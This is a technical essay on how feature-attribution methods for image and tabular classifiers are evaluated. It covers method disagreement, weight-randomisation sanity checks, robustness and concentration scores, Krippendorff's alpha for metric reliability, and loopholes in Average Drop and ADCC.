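| Signs reversed: −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
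| Minus sign dropped: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Shifted by one cell: 0.1, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.62 |

The second copy predicts the opposite effect for every ablation, yet three of the four scores are the same as for an exact copy of the original. SSIM is 1 because both of its factors become −1. In a window whose mean is close to zero, the constants dominate the first factor, so the same reversal gives an SSIM near −1.

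### When methods disagree about one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features and the order and signs of those features. All but one thought the attribution values could not be compared between methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

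The researchers turned these answers into six scores. Feature agreement is top-k overlap, and three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two scores are Spearman correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets:

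| Data | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, criminal defendants' records | 7 fields | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| News articles | Words | Same feature at the same rank in under 10% of the top 11 places for most pairs |
| Photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP | Image segments | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixels | Rank correlation 0.001 |

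The median correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite from this study therefore summarizes a very wide range of values. Some of the six scores also have a high minimum. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features, and any two such lists share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. This probably helps explain why feature agreement was among the higher scores on that dataset.

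On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This may be because the first pair measures only slopes, while the second also accounts for how far each feature is from its reference value. As in the earlier example with two pixels, the two kinds of measure can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model. Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling-based methods until their results settled or used far more samples than usual.

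Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attributions to choices about how to define a missing feature, which reference to use, which path to follow from reference to input, which perturbations to sample, and how to pass the output back through a network's layers. They consider the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually ill-posed. It becomes well-posed once someone fixes these choices, and a disagreement then reveals an error.

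Agreement between methods is weak evidence of quality, since two methods can share a mistake. Agreement also depends on the model. If a model has no interactions between features, Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same attributions when they use the same reference input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of agreement an adjustable part of a model's training. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that six methods mostly disagreed on language tasks, and concluded that rank correlation between methods doesn't measure their quality.

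Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. For a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited a method's theory or publication date, and for another third they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

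### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared a trained model's attributions with those of an untrained model. If the two sets of attributions are the same, the attribution method can't help debug the trained model. The paper's cautionary example was an edge detector, which produces convincing outlines of objects without using a model.

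"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layer. After each stage, it recomputed the attributions and compared them with the originals, using SSIM and the Spearman correlation of both the signed attributions and their absolute values. It repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

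Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly after randomisation. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its maps for a network that estimates a patient's age from a bone X-ray were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. When signs were ignored, their rank correlation stayed high, and a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap after several stages of randomisation. But when signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

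In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them, although accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Gradients again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit.

These results made randomisation a standard check, but the high correlations between absolute values were largely an artefact. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied to an earlier version of the test that used only absolute values. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives zero to every black pixel, whatever the network, and about 80% of pixels in the digit images are black. These shared zeros inflate rank correlation. If two otherwise unrelated attributions are zero at the same half of the pixels and positive elsewhere, their Spearman correlation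 is 6/7, or 0.86. If they share 80% of the pixels as zeros, it is 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Most of the remaining correlation came from the image itself, because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference. Multiplying one digit image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.42. Keeping the signs reduced it to 0.

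Similarity scores also did not reflect a large change in the sum of the attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its attributions sum to the difference between the network's score for the input and its score for a baseline. Randomising the network destroys the score for the original class, so the sum shrank towards zero. Rank correlation ignores scale, and rescaling a heatmap to a fixed range of colours hides the change from viewers.

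### Noise passes, and faithful attributions may not

This explanation doesn't apply to the result for guided backpropagation, but that result may depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps for the trained and random networks then reveal little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld instead built tasks with two objects per image. In one, a picture of an object such as an espresso sat beside a picture of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed. The paper relies on example maps, but these are enough to show that the method doesn't always ignore the weights.

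Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general problem with SSIM. The numerator of its second factor is 2σ_AB + C₂. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, which leaves only the small constant C₂. They prove that zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, which is the best result in this test, if patches of the two maps don't have negative covariance. Rank correlation has the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that gradient maps and random noise have an average similarity within 0.002 of zero on all their measures. A method can therefore improve its score by producing noisier attributions, and gradients of deep networks are already noisy.

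A faithful attribution should also stay partly the same after the randomisation. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still process the image as before. If they filter out a patch of lake, the layers above can't use it, and a faithful method gives the lake zero attribution before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers usually stay influential too. Binder and colleagues proved that if one of two equally large groups of signals is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights.

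Some networks barely change when one layer is randomised. ResNets, for example, contain skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so an attribution that changed completely would have been wrong.

These two effects help explain why the randomisation test conflicts with removal tests. On three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the randomisation test. It did substantially better than all three when Binder and colleagues blurred the top-ranked patches and measured the fall in the output. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the attribution, not to rank the methods that pass.

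Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test so it could still produce a score. One version averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before computing SSIM. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

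The other version drops similarity altogether. It sorts the attribution values into bins, computes the entropy of this histogram for the trained model and for a fully randomised one, and reports the relative increase:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

The reasoning is that a random model's attributions should be more disordered than a trained model's. Scoring the rise in entropy keeps the signs of the attributions and no longer rewards a method for being noisy from the start, since a noisy method's entropy has little room to rise. The score depends on the number of bins. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods across four combinations of dataset and network, and none was consistently best.

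Despite these objections, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still follows the older practice of randomising layers, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and comparing the maps by absolute rank correlation. It also uses absolute Pearson correlation, which indicates more similarity after the classification layer is randomised. Readers of such results should check whether the comparison kept the signs and left out features that must be zero.

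### Small changes to the input

Robustness scores ask whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, is the largest change in the attribution that any small change ε to the input can cause:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of ‖a(x) − a(x + ε)‖,

where a(x) is the list of attributions for input x and the bars denote distance. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over random changes. Researchers estimate both by sampling. Halving every attribution halves both scores, so comparing methods fairly means rescaling the attributions first, which removes their totals.

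Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, computed the average sensitivity of several methods on image classifiers. Lower values mean more stable attributions:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.994 | 0.964 | 1.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.888 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
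| SmoothGrad | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| VarGrad | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.747 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.515 | 0.483 | 0.832 |
| Weighted average of methods, chosen for low sensitivity | 0.424 | 0.410 | 0.505 |

On the first two networks, the most stable single method is guided backpropagation, whose attributions also changed least when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. An attribution that depends little on the model tends to change little when the model's behaviour changes. The last row shows that stability is easy to optimise for, since Decker and colleagues choose the weights for combining methods separately for each prediction to minimise this same score.

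Low robustness is ambiguous because the model's own behaviour may differ between similar inputs. Take the model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with zeros as the reference. At (1, 1.01), integrated gradients gives 1 to the first input and 0 to the second. At (1.01, 1), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The attribution reverses although the two points are close together, but the model's sensitivity reverses too. The output is sensitive to small changes in only the first input at the first point, and in only the second input at the second point. Shapley values are ½ and ½ at both points, so they are more stable but don't show this change in sensitivity.

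*Rethinking Robustness*, from December 2025, proposes a score that separates the method's instability from the model's. It counts an input x̃ as similar to x only if the two are close and the model gives them similar scores for the predicted class. The new score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between attributions over such inputs:

OSR = average of ‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖ over all x̃ with |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

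where F is the score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. Random noise is a poor source of such inputs. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of at most 0.06 did so 85% of the time. The proposal therefore trains a small image generator for each input, using about 1,500 copies of that input and a penalty based on the model's score.

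The experiments compared a well-trained network with a badly trained one on digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. For the photographs, the networks' accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity score ranked integrated gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for all three datasets, which would be expected if it measured the method and not the quality of training. The order could also be the same because OSR's formula doesn't rescale attributions, so methods that typically produce small numbers could get low scores on every network.

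Similar outputs don't guarantee similar behaviour, either. The minimum model returns 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), so OSR would count the two inputs as similar and penalise integrated gradients for showing a real switch in which feature determines the output. The limit on the output was also loose. For the example images, it allowed the class score to differ by up to 5, enough to change the odds of the class by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same.

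The same study found signs that robustness and faithfulness conflict. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while integrated gradients and input × gradient were less robust and more faithful. A lender may still want stability, since two nearly identical applicants should not get different reasons for rejection. But if the model treats them differently, a more stable attribution method would only hide that difference.

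### Gini and entropy

Concentration scores measure how much of a single attribution falls on a few features. Many papers treat concentration as a merit because a short list of reasons is easier to read.

To compute the Gini coefficient, sort the d absolute attributions from smallest to largest and call the k-th one bₖ. Then

Gini = Σ (2k − d − 1) bₖ / (d × Σ bₖ).

For the Shapley values 2.25, 1.25 and 1, this is (−2 × 1 + 0 × 1.25 + 2 × 2.25) / (3 × 4.5) = 0.185. Equal attributions give 0, and a single non-zero attribution gives 1 − 1/d, or 0.667 here. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses this score and treats a higher value as better.

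Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It turns each attribution into a share of the total, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|, and computes

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The shares are 0.5, 0.278 and 0.222, and their entropy is 1.04 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It can range from 0, when one feature has the whole share, to ln 3 = 1.10, when all three have equal shares. Bhatt and colleagues call this entropy "complexity" and want it to be low.

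The two scores respond differently to how somebody defines the features:

| Change to the attributions 2.25, 1.25 and 1 | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 1.04 |
| Multiply each by ten | 0.185 | 1.04 |
| Add 1 to each | 0.111 | 1.08 |
| Include three more features with attribution 0 | 0.593 | 1.04 |
| Split each feature into two equal halves | 0.185 | 1.73 |
| Reverse the sign of the last | 0.185 | 1.04 |

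A wide black border around a photograph can therefore raise the Gini coefficient without affecting the entropy, while a higher resolution can raise the entropy without affecting the Gini coefficient. Published values are comparable only if they were computed on the same inputs, divided into features in the same way.

Neither score measures whether the attribution is correct. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs that each contribute 1. The correct attribution gives 1 to every input, so it has the worst possible scores, a Gini of 0 and an entropy of ln 100 = 4.61. An attribution that gives all 100 to the first input is wrong but complete, and it has the best possible scores, a Gini of 0.99 and an entropy of 0. If each input is kept with probability ½, the linear datamodeling score is 1 for the correct attribution and about 0.1 for the wrong one. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that equal attributions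 count as complex even when they are faithful.

An attribution method can also score higher on concentration by missing important features. *GANMEX* (2020) explains why a classifier chose one class over another, and it uses the Gini coefficient on the assumption that only a few features distinguish similar classes. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros scored about as well as the best methods, but *GANMEX* suggests that this was partly because it wrongly hid key features. Features that equal the reference get zero attribution, and zeros raise the Gini coefficient.

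*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy may not match what people find complex. It also describes an alternative, effective complexity, which counts how many of the most important features must be kept to hold the model's expected error below a chosen limit. Computing it requires running the model, but it doesn't reward the wrong attribution in the example with 100 inputs, because keeping only the first input would leave the output far too low.

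Gini and entropy, like additive attribution, treat attributions as parts of a whole. If all attributions are positive and complete, the shares have a clear meaning. In the three-feature model, feature 1 accounts for half of the 4.5 by which the output exceeds the reference. But neither score tests whether a sum of attributions predicts the effect of an ablation, and the shares lose their meaning when signs cancel. The apartment's attributions of €30,000, €10,000, €0 and −€50,000 sum to −€10,000, so the cat ban accounts for 500% of the shortfall and the park for −300%. Entropy is undefined for negative shares. Taking absolute values makes the cat ban's share 56%, but the total is then €90,000, which is not the difference between any two predictions.

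## Testing whether the metric itself is reliable

Psychologists first check whether an anxiety test gives consistent results, because they can't compare its scores with a person's true level of anxiety. Two raters should score the same person alike, for example, and two questionnaires about the same trait should agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these checks to attribution metrics, whose scores also can't be compared with a known true value.

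In their analogy, each image is a rater and the attribution methods are the things it rates. The metric scores every method's attribution for that image, and the scores rank the methods. Three statistics describe how consistent the results are:

- Agreement between images: does the metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? Krippendorff's alpha measures this.
- Correlation between methods: do two methods score well on the same images?
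- Correlation between metrics: do two metrics give high scores to the same attributions?

Psychologists also check a test's reliability by giving it to the same person twice. Tomsett and colleagues left this check out because their network and attribution methods always gave the same output for the same input, but a metric that draws random subsets can still vary. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same 256 images from each dataset. For large photographs, the random draws accounted for a much larger share of the variance when the metric removed scattered pixels than when it removed whole segments.

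### Krippendorff's alpha on three images

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

It is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree more than random rankings would. Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images:

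| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean squared difference between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.44. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all 36 pairs of the nine pooled ranks, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the methods had ranked in reverse order on image 3 (3, 2, 1), alpha would be −0.19.

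For complete rankings without ties, alpha has a simpler meaning. Let r be the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. Then

alpha = r + (1 − r) / (number of images × number of methods).

In the table, r is 0.67 and the second term adds 0.04. With hundreds of images, the second term is close to zero, so an alpha of 0.4 means that the rankings from two randomly chosen images have a correlation of about 0.4.

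### What a low alpha says about a benchmark

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods (the size of the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP) and an edge detector, which ignores the network. Two of their metrics remove up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and average the drop in output. The third, which they call faithfulness, removes single pixels and correlates the drops in output with the pixels' attributions.

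| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is well below that. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores do not reliably predict how the methods will rank on new images.

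That is right for a single new image, but a benchmark averages over many. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how well the average rankings from two separate sets of N images will correlate:

N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

Reaching a correlation of 0.9 takes about 10 images if r is 0.48, 61 if r is 0.13 and 216 if r is 0.04. Even the least consistent metric in the table should therefore rank the four methods almost identically on two halves of the test set. A low alpha is a much bigger problem for someone deciding which of several explanations of one prediction to believe.

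The formula assumes that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight datasets and found that the rankings often changed from one dataset to another. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, which takes more computation. It beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but did worse on most images of handwritten digits by almost every metric.

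Alpha also depends on the methods being compared. If all the methods are equally good, even a perfect metric will rank them more or less at random. Adding an obviously bad method raises alpha, because it gets the same rank on most images. The edge detector had this effect in Tomsett and colleagues' test.

The same effect may explain some results from March 2026. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested metrics for uncertainty attributions, which divide a model's uncertainty about a prediction among the input features. One dataset had 11 measurements of each wine and the other had images of digits. They measured consistency by the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two inputs, which is almost the same as alpha:

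| Metric | Wine | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, tracking uncertainty | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Rise in a feature's rank after distorting it | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Stability under small input changes | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Entropy of the attribution | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with a theoretical approximation | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Three of these metrics depend heavily on the sample for at least one dataset. For the second metric, the choice of methods to compare probably matters. Its scores on the wine data varied widely, from about 0.7 for three attribution methods to −0.5 for SHAP and −2.0 for LIME. On the digits, the comparison excluded LIME, and all the methods scored between −0.44 and −0.14.

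Alpha also depends on the model. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, computed alpha for eight metrics and 12 attribution methods on five datasets. They then retrained the networks on partly masked images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the regions an attribution marks as important, but fell from 0.53 to 0.42 for a metric that reveals regions one at a time. An alpha computed for one combination of metric, model, dataset and attribution methods may therefore not hold for another.

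Gomez and Mouchère also estimated how many images a benchmark needs for the most frequent winner to stay the same with 95% probability. Their test sets had 100 to 200 images. With ordinary training, the benchmark needed on average 26% of these images to compare backpropagation-based methods, but 70% to compare perturbation-based methods.

### Consistent and wrong

A metric can rank methods identically on every image and still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read 5 kg too high.

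The mosaic test, for example, adds up positive and negative attributions on photographs of the target class and on the other photographs. Fresz and colleagues computed alpha for four methods that can produce negative values. For one network, alpha on mosaics of cats and cars was 0.89 for recall and 0.81 for precision. On mosaics of two similar dog breeds, it was 0.98 for recall and 0.24 for precision.

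The dog mosaics are where the test's main assumption is least plausible, since the two breeds share many features. Yet recall was most consistent there. The likely reason is that recall depends on how much of an attribution is positive. Suppose three methods scatter their attributions without regard to what the photographs show, but in different proportions of positive and negative:

| Positive share of the attribution | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
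|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Recall ranks these methods in the same order on every mosaic, so its alpha is 1, but none of them has located anything. Fresz and colleagues count the higher alpha of recall and specificity as an advantage over precision. The higher alpha may only reflect stable differences in the signs of the attributions, such as the near absence of negative values in B-cos.

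Agreement between metrics can mislead in the same way. The LATEC benchmark, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, presented at a 2024 conference, covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. For each method, they tested whether the metrics for one property gave it more similar ranks than chance would. On photographs, the faithfulness metrics passed in 44% of cases on average, the robustness metrics in 40% and the complexity metrics in all of them. (Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time.)

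Klein and colleagues trust the complexity metrics least, even though the three metrics, the Gini coefficient, entropy and a count of values above a threshold, give similar results. The results are similar because the metrics share a flaw. They all treat every pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region, although people would probably find the region easier to understand.

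### Why metrics disagree

The faithfulness metrics in LATEC sometimes disagree completely. On photographs, guided backpropagation came first of 17 methods on faithfulness correlation but last on ROAD. Tomsett and colleagues also found that their faithfulness metric correlated only weakly with a metric based on removing the most important pixels first. The correlation ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method.

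Sometimes two metrics disagree and both are right. In the three-feature model, the attribution computed by adding each feature alone and the one computed by removing each feature alone swapped ranks when the test removed two features instead of one. Neither test contained any noise, but each scored the attributions on a different prediction. Averaging the two scores would give both attributions 0.75 and hide the only difference between them.

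Different settings can also make metrics disagree. In LATEC, faithfulness correlation replaces pixels with black, one deletion test uses random values, another uses the mean colour, and insertion starts from a blurred image. Some of the disagreement between these metrics may come from their different reference inputs. Klein and colleagues also keep only positive attributions, so that they can include methods that never produce negative ones. This causes problems for metrics that sum attributions.

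The choice of replacement matters more in some tests than in others. When Gevaert and colleagues used the mean colour, a blur or random values in the same test on ImageNet, the correlations between the scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, far higher than for most pairs of different metrics. But in Tomsett and colleagues' test, switching from the mean colour to random colours changed the top-ranked method from gradient × input to SHAP.

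Noise can also cause low correlations between metrics. Suppose two metrics measure the same property, and repeating each one on the same images gives scores that correlate with the first run at r₁ and r₂. The two metrics will then correlate with each other at only about √(r₁ × r₂). If r₁ is 0.3 and r₂ is 0.4, the correlation between them will be about 0.35. Schiller and colleagues found correlations close to zero between two metrics meant to show whether uncertainty reaches the right features, and concluded that the metrics capture different aspects of that property. This may be true, but noisy metrics would give the same result, so researchers should repeat each metric on the same inputs before drawing that conclusion.

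High correlations also need checking. Tomsett and colleagues measured how much a model's output dropped when they removed the pixels SHAP ranked most important first, and when they removed the least important first. The two results had a correlation of 0.77. A large drop is good in the first test and bad in the second, so if they correlated the raw scores, the tests mostly disagreed about which images SHAP had explained well. This is probably because some predictions are fragile, and the output drops whichever pixels are removed. Fragile predictions can also make two attribution methods appear to succeed and fail on the same images. Subtracting each image's score for a random pixel order removes much of this effect.

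### The all-ones map and Average Drop

Trivial attributions can expose a bad metric quickly. A good example is Average Drop, a popular metric for image classifiers that dates from a 2018 paper on the attribution method Grad-CAM++. It rescales the attribution to a map m with values from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and measures the relative fall in the probability of the predicted class:

Average Drop = average over images of max(0, f(x) − f(x × m)) / f(x).

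Average Drop measures how much the predicted probability falls when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept. Lower is better, on the reasoning that those parts should be enough for the prediction. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026) that a map of all ones gets the best possible score, because it leaves the image unchanged and the probability doesn't fall. Consistency checks would not have revealed this. On the car photographs, Gomez and Mouchère found an alpha of 0.61 for Average Drop, far above the 0.07 for the opposite metric, which hides the highlighted parts.

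A 2021 metric, ADCC, tries to close this loophole by combining Average Drop with two other scores. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is 1 for a map of all ones. Coherency is the Pearson correlation between the map and a new map computed on the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ).

A harmonic mean is close to 0 if any of its parts is, so the all-ones map now fails. But a map with 0.5 almost everywhere still scores well. It only halves the brightness of the photograph, which most classifiers can tolerate, and its complexity is a moderate 0.5. Setting one pixel to 0 and another to 1 keeps the map from changing when the software rescales its values to the range 0 to 1.

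Domeniconi and colleagues tried this map on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real attribution methods. They propose ARCC, which replaces the Average Drop term with ROAD. Their version of ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and subtracts the output after removing the most important ones from the output after removing the least important ones. The half-bright map barely ranks the pixels, so the difference is close to 0. Invented but plausible values show how the scores combine:

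| Map | Coherency | 1 − complexity | 1 − Average Drop | ROAD | ADCC | ARCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere except one pixel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 almost everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Compact region from a real method | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Domeniconi and colleagues checked ARCC against known answers by training networks to recognise coloured shapes on crowded cartoon backgrounds unrelated to the class. The networks were about 99% accurate, so they had evidently learned to use the shapes. Of the metrics compared, ARCC correlated best with how closely each attribution matched the shape's pixels, and Average Drop correlated worst. On the FunnyBirds images, ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

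ARCC may lead on the shapes partly because many of them are small, which gives an advantage to a score that favours small highlighted regions. If a classifier relied on a tint over the whole photograph, the correct map would be nearly uniform, and both ADCC and ARCC would score it close to 0. Coherency and ROAD can also be negative, in which case a harmonic mean has no useful meaning. ADCC fixes the failure on the all-ones map and ARCC fixes the one on the half-bright map, but both favour compact explanations regardless of how faithful they are. Publishing the three parts separately would let readers see which one caused a low score.

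### Controls to run first

Several of the failures in this and earlier sections would have shown up in a few cheap control runs:

| Control | What a faithfulness metric should do | A metric that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random attribution, drawn separately for each input | Score it clearly below methods known to work | Recall in the mosaic test, if most random values are positive |
| Constant attribution | Score it no better than a random one | Average Drop |
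| Edge detector | Score it below methods that use the model | Removing the least important pixels first |
| Correct attribution for a model whose used features are known | Give it the best score | Overlap with a marked object when the model uses a watermark |

The random attribution also serves as a baseline for the score. Gevaert and colleagues generated a random attribution for every image and used a paired significance test to check whether each method beat it. On handwritten digits, most methods beat it on nearly all metrics. On larger images, many methods beat it on only some metrics.

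A constant attribution gives every pixel the same score, so ties need to be broken at random. If the software breaks them by position, it removes pixels row by row from one corner, and the test measures the effect of removing a compact region instead of removing pixels in an uninformative order.

The edge detector did best in Tomsett and colleagues' test when they removed the least important pixels first. It gives low values to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. A random attribution would not have exposed this weakness in the metric, so a trivial map that looks like a real explanation is worth including.

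For the last control, researchers can plant a feature and confirm that the model uses it, or write a small model by hand. If a model computes 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃, for example, a metric that uses sums or ranks should score attributions of 3, 2 and 1 better than attributions of 3, 1 and 2. Passing such a test is necessary but doesn't guarantee much. Tomsett and colleagues first tried simple models with known correct attributions, but the results did not predict those on their larger network.

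Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study before a full benchmark. In their example, they ran every metric on 64 ImageNet images, dropped those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept one from each group of highly correlated metrics. This saves computation, but a metric like recall in the mosaic test would easily pass the alpha threshold, so the controls should come first.

### What to report with a score

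A published score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details:

- **Output and features.** State whether the output is a probability, a log-probability or a class score, and whether the features are pixels, segments, words or sentences.
- **Reference input.** State what replaces a removed feature. If there is no obvious choice, report the scores for two.
- **Subset distribution.** Give the sizes of the subsets, how they were drawn and how many there were per input. For a removal curve, give the step size and where it stops. In the four-unit example, the sizes alone changed the LDS.
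- **Signs.** State whether the metric used signed values, absolute values or only positive ones. Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first when testing the low end of the ranking, and SHAP and gradient × input did worse than a random order. On the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, both did better than random.
- **Rescaling and ties.** Say whether the attributions were rescaled and how ties were broken.
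- **Spread across inputs.** Give the quartiles or standard deviation as well as the mean. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues had very narrow confidence intervals for the means, although scores varied widely between images. When comparing two methods, add the share of inputs on which each one wins.
- **Controls and consistency.** Give the scores of a random and a constant attribution on the same inputs. If reporting alpha, list the methods it compares.

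Most of this fits in a sentence or two. An invented example for a language model might read: "Mean LDS was 0.62 over 500 prompts (quartiles 0.48 and 0.75), using signed attributions and the log-probability of the original answer. For each prompt, we sampled 256 subsets of its sentences, keeping each sentence with probability ½; random attributions scored 0.00 and equal attributions 0.21." Because equal attributions scored 0.21, some of the 0.62 could come from counting the sentences that remain.
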